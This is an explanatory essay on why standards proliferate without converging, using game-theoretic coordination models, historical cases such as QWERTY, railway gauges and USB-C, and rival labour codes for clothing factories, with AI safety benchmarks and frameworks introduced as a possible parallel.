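# Why standards multiply without converging, and whether AI safety benchmarks and frameworks do the same

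## What does it mean to say that standards multiply without converging?

A standard is a published specification, requirement or method meant for several parties to follow, such as the shape of a plug, the layout of a data file or the steps of a safety inspection. Standards proliferate when people keep adding new ones for the same purpose while the old ones stay in use. The usual illustration is the webcomic xkcd's *Standards* (no. 927, 2011), in which two characters decide that 14 competing standards are ridiculous and set out to develop a universal one that covers everyone's needs, and soon there are 15 competing standards. The caption lists chargers, character encodings (the codes by which computers store text) and instant messaging as examples. AI safety is a newer candidate for that list, since companies, researchers and governments are all writing tests and rules for AI systems, some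 of them in the hope of unifying the rest.

The complaint is older than the comic. The computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum wrote in his textbook *Computer Networks*, "The nice thing about standards is that you have so many to choose from." The quotation page *Andrew S. Tanenbaum* cites the second edition, while a companion page, *Grace Hopper*, traces the joke to the 1981 edition and records rival attributions to Hopper, a pioneer of programming, and two other figures in the computer industry. Duff (1997) credited Hopper in *Depending on passing mechanism*, a reply on an online programmers' forum to someone who did not know the joke's source. NISO, an American body that writes standards for libraries and publishers, picked up the comic in the month it appeared. Its *Why are there so many standards?* (2011) pairs the comic with former congresswoman Connie Morella's 2006 remark that standards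 are like toothbrushes because everybody wants one and nobody wants to use anybody else's.

These are not quite the same joke. Tanenbaum's is about number, and Morella's is about reluctance to use what other people have made. The comic adds a mechanism, in which the attempt to cure the problem makes it worse by one. That mechanism is a claim about the world, and it can be false. It has three parts:

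1. The authors of the new standard intend it to replace the existing ones.
2. Some parties adopt it.
3. The existing standards stay in use anyway.

If nobody intended a new standard to replace the existing ones, it may serve a new purpose, or it may duplicate them because its creators never thought of unifying anything. Duplication still adds to the number of standards, but not through a failed attempt to unify them. A new standard may also fail to be adopted. The Open Data Institute's *When not to create a new standard* warns that a standard with little support from its intended community may go entirely unused, and *Standardization Cycles* (2012) treats the writing of a standard and its spread as separate, though closely linked, steps. If the old standards fall out of use, the new one has replaced them as intended.

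### Kinds of standard, and who writes them

The importance of convergence depends on what the standards are for. Compatibility standards let products work together. The economist Joseph Farrell gives as examples the thread sizes of nuts and bolts and the protocols that all internet devices share. Conduct standards, such as labour codes and risk-management rules, set out how an organisation should behave. Measurement standards define how to measure something so that results from different places are comparable.

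Other authors classify standards differently. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), a review of the sociology of standards, distinguishes four types: procedural standards, which lay down steps to take under specified conditions; performance standards, which set an outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of complications for a surgical operation; design standards, which specify the features of products; and terminological standards, such as the international classification of diseases. A conduct standard can be either procedural or performance-based. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) lists eight purposes, including measurement, compatibility, health and safety, and the spreading of technical knowledge. Swann writes that a shared measure lets the maker of a better product show that it is better and lowers the buyer's risk, which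 applies readily to AI.

The practical difference is how hard it is to follow two standards at once. A company can obey two labour codes with some extra paperwork, and a thermometer can show both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a bolt cannot have two threads. Compatibility standards also have network effects, meaning that each user benefits when more people use the same one. Jokes about chargers therefore do not necessarily apply to codes of conduct or tests.

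*Standardization* (Grillo, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), a review of 1,313 papers, describes three routes by which a standard can emerge. The market may select it, a standards organisation may publish it for voluntary use, or a government agency may issue it. Clingendael's *The strategic reach of technical standards* gives Microsoft's operating system as an example of the market route. The routes often combine. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, Wi-Fi came from both committees and the market, and government may have been involved as well in the charging connectors for electric cars in the EU.

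The USB-C plug also passed through several organizations. According to Clingendael, an industry consortium developed it, the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as a formal standard, and the European Commission then asked a European standards body to take it up as a step toward making it a legal requirement. Official backing does not guarantee a single standard, however. In *Standards for Global Markets*, Buthe (2010) describes several public agencies that each write their own specification and compete for users, with none having exclusive authority.

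### Where AI tests and policies fit

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. The term covers automated question sets, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) and trials with human experts. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, covers only automated evaluations, which it describes as one subset of a broad field. In these, software, often another language model, grades the answers.

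A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks or prompts, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper on wireless communications, divides a benchmark into a motivating comparison, a sample of tasks and a measure of performance. In one of its cases, the comparison is between algorithms that estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal. The task sample is a particular simulated system, specified down to the number of antennas, and the measures are error rates. The paper notes that ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, supplied only the task sample, while the contest built around it supplied the comparison and the measure.

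A benchmark becomes a standard only when others use it as a common measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) includes this condition in its definition of a benchmark, which is a combination of data and metric "picked up by a community of researchers" for comparing methods. In a later version of the definition, from *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a community only "typically" chooses the benchmark. In ordinary usage, people call a test a benchmark from the day its authors post it online. That does no harm as long as nobody counts every posted test as a standard. A test is a proposal until someone outside the original team reports a score on it.

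There are also conduct standards for how people run benchmarks. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft of this kind. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. For example, a company might commit to testing how much each new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and to adding certain protections if the results cross a threshold. A framework has the form of a conduct standard, but each company writes one for itself, as it would a staff handbook. A dozen companies can therefore have a dozen frameworks without fighting over a standard. Rivalry begins when a regulator, a customer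 or another developer wants every company to follow the same framework.

### What can happen after a new standard appears

When a new standard enters a field that already has some, and at least a few parties adopt it, there are five possible outcomes.

- Replacement: the new standard drives out the old. USB-C has displaced mini-USB, micro-USB and Apple's own connector on new phones. explain xkcd's *Standards*, a fan-written commentary on the comic, gives the credit to European legislation, since a better plug alone would not have done it.
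- Merger: the rivals become one. In 1995 two groups of electronics companies gave up competing designs for a high-density video disc and agreed on the DVD.
- Alignment under an umbrella standard: several standards remain, and a further standard sets rules for all of them. Clocks in Paris and New York show different hours but follow one world scheme. As Timmermans and Epstein note, separate time zones became possible only through an overarching framework that specified time itself.
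- Coexistence with a division of labour: each standard has its own job. A phone uses Wi-Fi to reach the internet and Bluetooth to reach the headphones.
- Competition for the same purpose: users face two or more standards that do nearly the same work. Office documents come in two open formats, ODF and OOXML, and a file can lose something on its way from one to the other.

Multiple standards are a problem in the strict sense only when they compete to serve the same purpose. Egyedi's *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards* defines competing standards as "functionally equivalent and/or largely overlapping" and shows how the burden grows with their number. If users of *n* incompatible standards all want to exchange data with one another, each standard needs a converter to each of the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) converters in all. Each version counts separately, so two standards,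 one with two versions and one with three, make five specifications and need 20 converters. The comic's fifteenth standard raises the number from 182 to 210. For conduct standards, the counterpart of a converter is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. One table can serve in both directions, so 14 standards need 91 crosswalks and 15 need 105.

These figures are upper limits, because few people need every possible pairing, as Egyedi acknowledges in a footnote. The economist Knut Blind, whose argument Egyedi reviews, concluded that competition between standards fosters innovation. Egyedi and a co-author had objected that this reasoning fits products competing in a market better than documents negotiated by committees, and two other researchers replied that the objection relied too heavily on one case, that of ODF and OOXML. So a field with competing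 standards would not necessarily be better off with fewer.

Real cases can fit more than one of the five outcomes. In character encoding, one of the comic's other two examples, Unicode largely won. It looks like an umbrella because it is a common set of characters with several encodings, such as UTF-8 and UTF-16, but older encodings such as Windows-1252 are still around and, according to explain xkcd, still cause bugs. Instant messaging, the other example, is closer to the joke. The companies made little or no effort to connect their services, and ActivityPub, which its designers intended to be a universal protocol, became one more competitor.

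Whether standards count as duplicates also depends on how broadly their purpose is defined. In early 2017 Todd Carpenter, the executive director of NISO, reviewed the standards that library systems use to exchange data about loans. NISO maintained two and had begun work on a related one for electronic resources, a British group was developing another, and the International Organization for Standardization had its own. Carpenter accepted that each served its own role but thought that such a small community should consolidate them. The standards duplicate one another if their purpose is "running a library's loans", but they divide the labour if each task is considered separately. The same choice arises with AI, where "measuring safety" can be treated as one purpose or several dozen.

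### What would count as evidence

A rising number of standards does not show that they are failing to converge, because the field may have new things to standardise. A country that starts making electric cars, for example, will need standards for charging them. Swann reports estimates, from studies of five countries, that growth in the catalogue of standards may account for between an eighth and a quarter of productivity growth over the periods studied, which would be odd if most additions were redundant. But Swann also warns that a plain count is a "mixed bag" of standards that work in quite different ways, some of them harmful, so the count cannot establish whether standards are converging.

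Counting organisations has the same weakness. In *Institutional aspects of standardization*, Werle (2000) found that conflict over who should standardise what had stayed comparatively low in telecommunications and information technology, even though an informal sector of new standards groups had grown up beside the traditional ones.

A count of standards can also be too low. The internet's addressing protocol has two incompatible versions, IPv4 and IPv6, which run side by side. Egyedi treats them as rivals because they cause the same trouble as rival standards do, though a catalogue might list them as one standard and its update.

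Better evidence addresses each part of the claim. The first step is to define the purpose narrowly enough that a user could sensibly choose one standard over another. A new standard's founding documents often show whether its creators meant to replace or unify the existing ones. Evidence of adoption comes from the products outsiders build, the contracts they sign, or, for a benchmark, the scores they report.

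The persistence of old standards has to be defined more carefully, because old technologies hardly ever die off completely, as Carpenter remarks. If a single remaining user counted as persistence, the comic's claim would be true in nearly every case and therefore uninformative. A fairer test is whether first-time adopters still choose the old standard some years after the new one became available.

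By that test, the claim can fail in several ways. New users may abandon the old standards or ignore the new one. Standards that seem to compete may serve different purposes. A field can also keep all fifteen of its standards and still converge, if their requirements come to match or if a product that does well on one reliably does well on the others. To detect this kind of convergence, one has to compare the standards' requirements, or test the same product against several of them and see whether the results agree, rather than only count the standards.

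## Why do users of a standard fail to agree on one?

Whether a new standard replaces the old ones depends largely on the people and firms who have to use it. Where network effects are strong, these users would often like to agree on one standard. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how users who would all benefit from a common standard can still end up without one. Their models are about compatibility standards, and they apply to labour codes or tests only to the extent that users of those also benefit from choosing the same one.

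### A shared gain and a private one

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the choice as a game between two players. Player 1 prefers standard X and player 2 prefers standard Y. If each adopts its own favourite, their products do not work together and each receives a payoff of B. If both adopt the same standard, each receives C, and the player whose favourite it is receives an extra D. As long as C is larger than B, the game has two stable outcomes, with both players on X or both on Y. (Economists call these Nash equilibria, because neither player can do better by changing its choice alone.)

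Suppose B is 4, C is 6 and D is 1, and the payoff from either mismatch is 4. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 adopts X | Player 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adopts X | 7, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 adopts Y | 4, 4 | 6, 7 |

The player that gives way receives 6 instead of 7, so a meeting or a coin toss would settle the matter. If D rises to 10, the winner receives 16 and the loser still receives 6. Matching is still worth 2 more to the loser than a mismatch, but getting one's own way is now worth 10 more than giving way. If the players have to choose at the same moment, each has to guess whether the other will give way. With D at 1, a player does better to insist on its favourite if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to give way. With D at 10, that threshold falls to about 14%. (The general formula for the threshold is (C − B) / (2(C − B) + D).) When both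 players reason like this, they both insist and each receives 4.

A firm can gain privately from a standard if its customers already own that design, since it would have to pay to upgrade them if another were chosen. It may also gain from a head start in making products for that design, or from patents it hopes to license. Farrell and Simcoe add that doubt about quality makes the conflict worse, because users who cannot easily measure performance grow sceptical of what interested parties tell them.

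A mismatch can also last when nobody is bluffing. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) gives an example with three players and three standards, where each player has a different favourite. Each player receives $2 for every player on its standard, including itself, plus $3 if the standard is its favourite. When each uses its own favourite, everyone receives $5. A player who moves alone to another standard receives only $4, so nobody has a reason to move, even though all three would receive at least $6 each if they shared a standard.

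The players can avoid this by choosing in turn. Suppose player 1 publicly commits to its favourite standard. If player 2 joins, player 3 gets $6 by joining and $5 by staying out, so it joins. Player 2 expects this and joins too. But Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, doubt that this reasoning works for many users, because the first to choose must trust that everyone after it will see the earlier choices and reason about them in the same way.

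Some firms do not want to share a standard with their rivals. Simcoe and Watson compare this to a game they call "pesky little brother", in which one child wants company and the other wants to get away. AOL ran the largest of the early instant messaging services and had already published its protocol on the internet, so connecting to it was not technically hard, but AOL blocked rivals that tried. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, worked on several open standards for messaging, but most of the big services refused to connect. Better design did not help, because the obstacle was a firm that benefited from being incompatible.

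### Waiting for someone else to go first

So far the players have known what the others want. In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that, with such complete information, an industry would not stay with an old standard if every firm in it would prefer a new one. Farrell and Klemperer explain why, using two groups of users. If the first group switches, the second will want to follow. The first group knows this, so it can switch without fear of ending up alone.

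The answer changes when each firm knows only its own preferences. *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries* (Kretschmer, 2007) describes a simplified version of this case with three types of firm. Enthusiasts switch early in the hope that others will follow, followers switch only after another firm has, and intransigents never switch. No firm can tell which type the others are. If an early switch leads the followers to switch too, the result is called a bandwagon.

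A two-firm example shows where the lines between the three sorts fall. The numbers are illustrative. Each firm's eagerness for the new standard, *i*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the firm itself knows it. A firm can switch in round 1 or in round 2, each sees what the other did in round 1, and nobody can switch back. The payoffs to a firm are:

- 0 if both firms stay on the old standard
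- −0.2 if it stays and the other switches
- *i* − 0.4 if both switch
- *i* − 0.8 if it switches and the other stays.

If a firm's rival has already switched, the firm's payoff is *i* − 0.4 if it also switches and −0.2 if it stays, so it switches if *i* is above 0.2. A firm whose *i* is below 0.2 stays even then, and is called an intransigent.

Next take a firm deciding whether to lead. Four times out of five the other firm is above 0.2 and will end up on the new standard too, for a payoff of *i* − 0.4. Otherwise the leader is stranded with *i* − 0.8. On average, leading pays *i* − 0.48. A firm that waits receives *i* − 0.4 if the other one leads, and 0 if it does not. Call the eagerness at which firms start to lead *t*. The chance that the other firm leads is then 1 − *t*, and a firm exactly at *t* finds leading and waiting equally good, which gives

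*t* − 0.48 = (1 − *t*)(*t* − 0.4)

or *t*² − 0.4*t* − 0.08 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.546. If nobody has moved by round 2 then nobody will, since both firms must be below 0.546, and a firm that switched alone would lose at least 0.25.

| What happens | Which pairs of firms | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both switch | At least one above 0.546, neither below 0.2 | 52% |
| Both stay | Both below 0.546 | 30% |
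| The new standard joins the old | One above 0.546, the other below 0.2 | 18% |

The 18% is a small version of the comic's outcome, and it can happen without either firm acting foolishly. The firm that switched made a reasonable bet that its partner would follow, but the partner would not move. Unless the first firm's eagerness is above 0.8, it would now prefer not to have switched.

Economists have worried more about cases inside the 30%. Two firms at 0.5 would each gain 0.1 if both switched, and either would follow the other, but neither moves first. The same goes for any two firms between 0.4 and 0.546, which make up about 2% of all cases with these numbers. Bandwagons can also lead firms to switch at a combined loss. A leader at 0.55 and a follower at 0.22 both end up on the new standard, with payoffs of 0.15 and −0.18, for a total loss of 0.03. The follower switches only because being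 the last one on the old standard would be worse.

Farrell and Klemperer note that talking first need not help when preferences are private. Suppose that each firm announces, before round 1, whether it would like both of them to switch. Firms above 0.4 say yes. Firms below 0.4 say no, including those between 0.2 and 0.4 that would follow if the other led. Two firms at 0.5, which would otherwise have stayed, now both say yes and switch. But half of the firms that say no would never follow, so for a firm at 0.57 that hears a no, leading is worth 0.57 − 0.6 on average, and it stays. Without the announcement it would have led, and a partner at 0.3 would have followed. Both firms still switch in 52% of cases. The share that ends with both standards in use falls from 18% to 16%, and the share in which both firms stay rises from 30% to 32%.

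### Users the old standard already has

Usually an old standard also has an installed base, meaning its existing users and what they have invested in it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that this can distort the choice for or against a new standard. When users have to move gradually, the first to switch are temporarily cut off from most of the others and bear more than their share of the burden. A worthwhile switch may therefore never start, a problem known as excess inertia. But there can also be excess momentum, where newcomers to the market adopt the new standard too readily because they do not count the loss to the people they leave behind.

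Momentum toward a new standard can be excessive. Suppose a group of new users would gain 10 from joining the old standard and 11 from adopting a new one, while existing users would lose 3 if the newcomers chose the new one. The newcomers choose the new standard and are 1 better off, but users as a whole are 2 worse off. The popular idea that people always keep old standards for too long therefore doesn't follow from network effects alone.

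Farrell and Klemperer repeat two animal comparisons to explain inertia. Horses tied to one another do not wander far, because none can move alone and standing still is easier to agree on than any particular direction. Penguins want to dive for fish, but each would rather another went first in case there are predators in the water. The remedies differ because the horses need someone to name a direction, while the penguins need someone to bear the early risk or pay for it.

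American railways had both problems. According to Simcoe and Watson, builders were using at least 23 different track gauges in the 1860s. A new line usually matched its neighbours, so regions developed a common gauge, but workers had to move freight from one train to another at the borders between them, which was expensive. By the 1880s two main gauges remained, one of them concentrated in the South. In 1886 a cartel of southern railways and steamship companies organised the conversion of some 13,000 miles of track within about two months. Lines in the deep South, far from the border, had little to gain, but went along once the cartel had convinced them that all their neighbours were changing too. The cartel also fixed prices, so its members kept the benefit. Simcoe and Watson leave open whether the switch would have happened without a cartel.

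In a fast-growing market, new users soon far outnumber the installed base, and the first users to switch are not isolated for long. Farrell and Saloner found that an incumbent can keep a new standard out permanently with a temporary price cut, which only has to last until enough users have committed to the old one. When the standards are completely incompatible and the market is growing slowly, the new one may need to be enormously better. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, used "ten times better" as a rule of thumb.

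### The argument over the keyboard

This inertia suggests that markets may get stuck with inferior standards. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David made famous among economists in 1985. He argued that QWERTY became dominant through small historical accidents, such as a prominent contest won by an especially good typist who happened to use it. He also argued that it stayed dominant over better layouts, notably Dvorak, because typists, typing schools and keyboard makers all relied on one another's choices.

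In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They also pointed out that rival keyboards had competed hard at the time, in contests and in the market. Farrell and Klemperer summarise this view as holding that the technical evidence is mixed and weak, or suggests a disadvantage of perhaps a few per cent. A difference that small would not justify retraining, even for a typist who never used anyone else's keyboard.

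Farrell and Klemperer reply that people who have not yet learned to type still choose QWERTY, even though they have no old habits to unlearn. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY is 5% slower, then using the same layout as everyone else must be worth at least 1% of earnings to them. That is surprisingly large, given that most people type on their own keyboard and can reprogram it, and it suggests to Farrell and Klemperer that even network effects that are easy to dismiss can be powerful. But the calculation assumes the 5%, which the two sides dispute. Someone who was sure that the network effect was tiny could instead conclude that QWERTY can hardly be slower at all. Farrell and Klemperer find this hard to believe, because nearly the same layout has lasted across languages and through large changes in technology, and it would be odd if it were close to ideal for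 all of them.

Evidence on typing speeds can help show whether people should switch keyboard layouts today, but not whether the nineteenth-century market was right to settle on one so early, when better designs might still come along. Nobody at the time could profit from keeping the choice open for typists of the 1940s. Later cases do not resolve the dispute either. In software, Liebowitz and Margolis found that the products that succeeded were those reviewers rated highly. The economist Timothy Bresnahan answered that this holds only in the rare periods when a market is open, so quality is necessary for success but not sufficient.

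Both sides agree that users converged on QWERTY; the complaint is that a rival could not displace it. The case is therefore evidence about how old standards survive, and it does not support the idea that new ones accumulate beside them. If anything, it suggests that where network effects are strong, a new standard will usually fail to find users.

### Two newcomers and one incumbent

An old standard is even harder to replace when several new ones compete to succeed it. Economists call it splintering when users divide among incompatible standards even though they would all be better off sharing one. In the early 1970s, record companies offered quadraphonic sound, which used four channels where stereo used two. CBS, JVC and RCA each backed a different system. There were few recordings for any of them, so listeners held off and stereo remained the standard. Competing systems also held back stereo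 broadcasting on AM radio in the United States. The systems were about equally good, and the government declined to pick one. Stations were also reluctant to choose one together because they feared breaking antitrust law.

Kretschmer's model shows how this works with two users, an old technology, and either one or two new ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that switching costs 10 and that matching the other user is worth 6. The other user has a 40% chance of being an enthusiast and a 10% chance of being a follower. With one new technology, an enthusiast will lead if the technology is worth at least 7 to it on its own merits. With two equally good ones, the threshold rises to 7.9, because both users may switch at the same time to different technologies. An enthusiast who values the new technology at 7.5 would therefore lead if there were only one, but would not with two. Even enthusiasts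 above 7.9 wait a quarter of the time to see which one the other user chooses.

In Kretschmer's model, adding a second new technology that is nearly identical to the first always lowers users' expected welfare. Adding one that appeals to different people can raise it, especially when enthusiasts are scarce and followers are common, because someone is then more likely to be keen enough to adopt first. But users in the model pay a fixed cost, and nobody sponsors the technologies. Where companies own the technologies and subsidise early users to attract others, competition between two new technologies may lead to a switch that a single supplier would not have paid for.

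In the comic, the new standard fails because the fourteen old ones stay in use. In Kretschmer's model, the new standards are the reason the old one survives, so two groups that each try to unify a field may together leave it unchanged.

### Four ways to reach compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes by which users can reach compatibility, of which leaving everyone to choose for themselves is one.

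When rival sponsors compete for those users, the result is a standards war. It can end quickly, because the first sponsor to attract many users may win the whole market. It can also make buyers hesitate. The announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed sales of DVD players for a time, as buyers waited to see which would last. Those who choose the losing standard are left with equipment that nobody supports. Still, a war can show what a standard is good for. Bluetooth's designers intended it for home networks, and it became established in headsets and keyboards only after Wi-Fi had taken over home networking. Some wars end in compromise, as the one between the makers of two kinds of 56K modem did.

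The parties can instead negotiate inside a standard-setting body. Most of these bodies work by consensus, which typically requires a large majority and a formal answer to every serious objection. Members compare the designs on technical grounds, so their choice may well be better than a market's. The process is slow, however, because anyone who expects to lose has an incentive to hold out. In a model that Farrell and Saloner published in 1988, committees reach agreement more often than markets but more slowly, and combining the two works better than using a committee alone. Members sometimes break a deadlock by agreeing on only part of a standard and leaving the disputed parts optional, which makes later converters cheaper but leaves some incompatibility. The bodies usually have no power to make anyone adopt the result, and they have their own interests in writing standards.

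Someone with enough influence can also choose the standard. Wal-Mart did this for the radio tags that track goods by committing itself to one specification, and the US government did it when it moved television broadcasting from analogue to digital. This avoids both the waiting and the haggling. In the three-player game above, a payment of only $1.01 would move a player from its own favourite to the leader's. But the leader may choose badly, or choose what protects its own position. Governments in particular often lack the technical knowledge, and a standard they have backed is hard to drop.

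Finally, users can give up on a single standard and make do with several. They can use a converter, which translates between two standards, or they can multi-home, which means using several standards at once, as shops do when they accept several kinds of payment card. Either way, nobody has to abandon an investment or agree on anything in advance. Converters can work poorly, though. Farrell and Simcoe cite the widespread belief that device drivers, the software that translates between a computer and its printer or keyboard, are the most common cause of system failures. A firm that benefits from incompatibility may also block converters. When Atari built one so that its customers could play Nintendo games, Nintendo used its rights over a chip in the cartridges to stop it.

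There is little evidence on how often users take each of these routes. One study that Farrell and Simcoe cite identified 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop and estimated that 20% came from single companies, 44% from industry consortia and 36% from formally accredited bodies. Knowing who wrote a standard doesn't establish how users settled on it, since a consortium may publish a design that has already won in the market. Farrell and Simcoe suspect that economists have paid more attention to wars and dominant firms than to committees and converters partly because the theory is easier.

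### Swarms, and using several standards at once

Overlapping standards may be a useful stage in a technology's development rather than a war. Andrew Updegrove's *Product Evolution and “Standards Swarms”* (Consortium Standards Bulletin, 2007) describes a "swarm" of standards then appearing for connecting mobile devices, including a tiny USB plug, wireless USB and an easier way to set up secure Wi-Fi. Updegrove thought the swarm was healthy because when a technology is changing fast, nobody knows yet what users will want from a standard, and waiting for agreement would halt product development. Updegrove compared it to evolution after a mass extinction, when many new species appear and most later die out. In a settled market, several standards for one job may just be a nuisance.

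Farrell and Simcoe borrow the phrase but use it slightly differently, for settings where network effects are weak compared with the demand for variety. Image formats are an example. Some compress better, others keep more detail, and a computer can open nearly all of them. Updegrove sees a swarm as a stage and expects the number of standards to fall as the technology matures, while Farrell and Simcoe think it can last as long as users' needs differ. We can't tell which account is right from an early count of standards. Updegrove supports his optimism with only an analogy and a few news items, and gives no record of how many swarms did thin out.

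Simcoe and Watson argue that a division among standards is likely to be wasteful when network effects are strong, users want much the same thing, and they have already spent so much that converters, multi-homing or a joint switch would be too expensive. Programming languages don't meet the second condition. Programmers would gain from sharing more code, but a language that handles text well may be poor at fast calculation, so there are many languages.

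Multi-homing matters because it changes what a user has to give up. In the two-player game, the losing side had to abandon its favourite to match the other. If it can use both standards, it will add the winner's and keep its own, as long as the extra cost is less than the loss from abandoning its own. Multi-homing also makes it easier for new standards to gain users. Early DVD players could not record, but households bought them anyway and kept their video recorders. Adding a second machine was much easier for them than switching to a new keyboard layout is for a trained typist.

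That ease of entry makes it harder to reach a single standard. Farrell and Klemperer note that when the Bell telephone company refused to connect its early network to those of independent companies, some customers subscribed to both, which partly weakened the network effect. Because these customers could reach everyone, they had less reason to insist on one network. Farrell and Simcoe report Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that one platform will dominate where network effects are strong relative to the demand for variety, starting a new platform is expensive, and using several platforms at once is costly. If using several is not costly, the market can support more than one for a long time.

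Suppose the two firms in the worked example can now deal with each other across the two standards at no cost, through a converter or by keeping a spare connection to both. Each firm then receives *i* − 0.4 for making the new standard its main one and 0 for keeping the old, whatever the other does, so it has no reason to wait for the other or to follow it. Both firms move in 36% of cases and neither does in 16%. In the other 48%, the old and new standards carry on side by side, compared with 18% before. The firms are better off, with an average payoff of 0.18 each instead of 0.11, and neither would gain by pressing the other to change.

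## Why do organisations keep writing new standards?

Models of adoption usually start with the new standard already on offer, but writing one takes meetings, staff and money. Carl Cargill, a veteran of computing standards committees, estimates in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* that 100 or more standards consortia had formed each year for about twenty years. Supporters of an idea go "venue shopping" for a body to take it on, and if none suits them, they create one. The body expects something in return, such as income from publishing the standard, more members or higher dues, and it receives some of this before anyone uses the standard.

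Cargill's estimate doesn't separate consortia that took on new work from those that duplicated old work. Telling them apart requires looking at particular industries, and some of the most detailed studies are about conduct standards.

### Rival codes for clothing factories

Clothing brands and retailers buy much of what they sell from factories they don't own, often in poorer countries. Several organisations offer them a labour code for those factories and a way to check that the factories follow it. Fransen (2010), in *Minding their own business*, a doctoral thesis, describes eight of these organisations, all but one of which compete for the same brands and retailers. The main ones are:

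| Organisation | Main backers | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Labor Association (FLA), US | Large brands | Certifies brands; its code has no living wage |
| Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), US | Student activists and universities | Raises the alarm about factories that make university-branded clothes |
| Social Accountability International (SAI), US | A consumer movement and, until 2006, a global union | Commercial auditors certify factories |
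| WRAP, US | Businesses | Code based on local labour law |
| Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), UK | Companies, charities and unions | Members try out methods and share what they learn |
| Fair Wear Foundation (FWF), Netherlands | Dutch unions, Dutch Oxfam and the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist network | Strict code; brands carry the responsibility, under outside review |
| Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), Europe | Retailers | Commercial auditors check suppliers |

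The founders of WRC, WRAP and BSCI started them because they disagreed with what already existed. The founders of the other four knew about one another's plans, and went ahead because they thought their own had something to add, such as a national base or a better way of checking factories. On Fransen's account, none of the seven began as an attempt to unify the rest, so their number grew through disagreement rather than through attempts at unification, as in the comic.

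In 2000 Charles Sabel, Dara O'Rourke and Archon Fung argued that the rivalry would be healthy if the organisations were open about their results, because outsiders could compare them and each would try to match the best. But a decade later convergence was "virtually absent", according to *Why do private governance organizations not converge* (Fransen, 2011). Fransen counted seven organisations with different approaches, up from five when convergence was first predicted. They had not agreed on a common code and did not recognise one another's monitoring.

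In 2004 FLA, WRC, SAI, ETI and FWF tried to work together, joining the Clean Clothes Campaign in a project called JO-IN, partly because the US labour department disliked funding four American organisations with similar aims. The organisers left out the business-run organisations. After almost a year the members agreed a common code, which included a living wage, but they adopted it only for the project, and FLA in particular made no promise to use it afterwards. The members then planned trials in Turkish factories, which, according to early accounts, might establish which organisation's methods worked best. In 2006 a representative of FWF said the trials were "not meant to be a beauty contest", and by the end of that year the members had dropped the comparison, leaving only a study of wages and union rights in a few factories.

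The 2011 article gives several reasons for the failure. Clothing firms vary so much in size, country and place in the supply chain that they want different things from a code, and the unions and campaign groups were also divided. Who ran the system mattered as much as how well it worked, because a labour code affects the balance of power between companies and workers. It also mattered because a group with a permanent role in inspections or on a board could lose that role in a merger. Some of the organisations had also grown out of conflicts with each other. In 2006, students who supported WRC launched a website attacking FLA that copied the look of FLA's own site.

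According to Fransen's thesis, many groups were still working out what they wanted when the organisations were being set up. Ten years later, each could easily see what it would lose under any given plan to unify. This suggests that talks to unify a field get harder the longer they are delayed, although one failed project is weak evidence for a general rule. Of the four industries that Fransen and Conzelmann compare in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards*, some did end up with a single organisation.

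The wording of the codes became more alike as more firms adopted codes based on the conventions of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The disagreement moved to enforcement, and two blocs formed. One served mainly big brands, held the brand responsible, and gave unions and campaigners some say. The other served mainly general and discount retailers, and left responsibility with suppliers and inspection with commercial auditors. Comparing only the text of the codes would have shown convergence and missed this difference in enforcement, which a factory worker with a complaint would have noticed.

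This may not be a problem. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, who reviewed the article in the blog post *Luc Fransen* (2011), took from it that codes are products like any others. If customers want different codes, a market will supply them, and the better remedy may be disclosure rules for everyone who sells a code. That argument works best if the customers are also the people the code protects. Here the code was for workers, but its customers were brands and retailers.

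### Shopping for approval

Retailers are often suspected of founding their own organisations to get easier rules. BSCI partly fits this suspicion. Its founders borrowed from SAI's system, but they made the living wage an aspiration, let members begin with lower requirements, and wrote the programme without unions or campaign groups. Fransen warns against explaining everything this way, since some companies prefer strict codes and others do not choose codes by their content.

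Outsiders may not trust an easy rule. Unions, Oxfam and the Clean Clothes Campaign all refused to join BSCI's advisory board. BSCI then approached SAI, which had a code that companies had negotiated with unions and charities. In the deal the two announced in autumn 2006, BSCI made the living wage a requirement and dropped the lower first step. In return, its members could point to a respected code without opening their own organisation to outside control. The global union and another labour group left SAI's board in protest.

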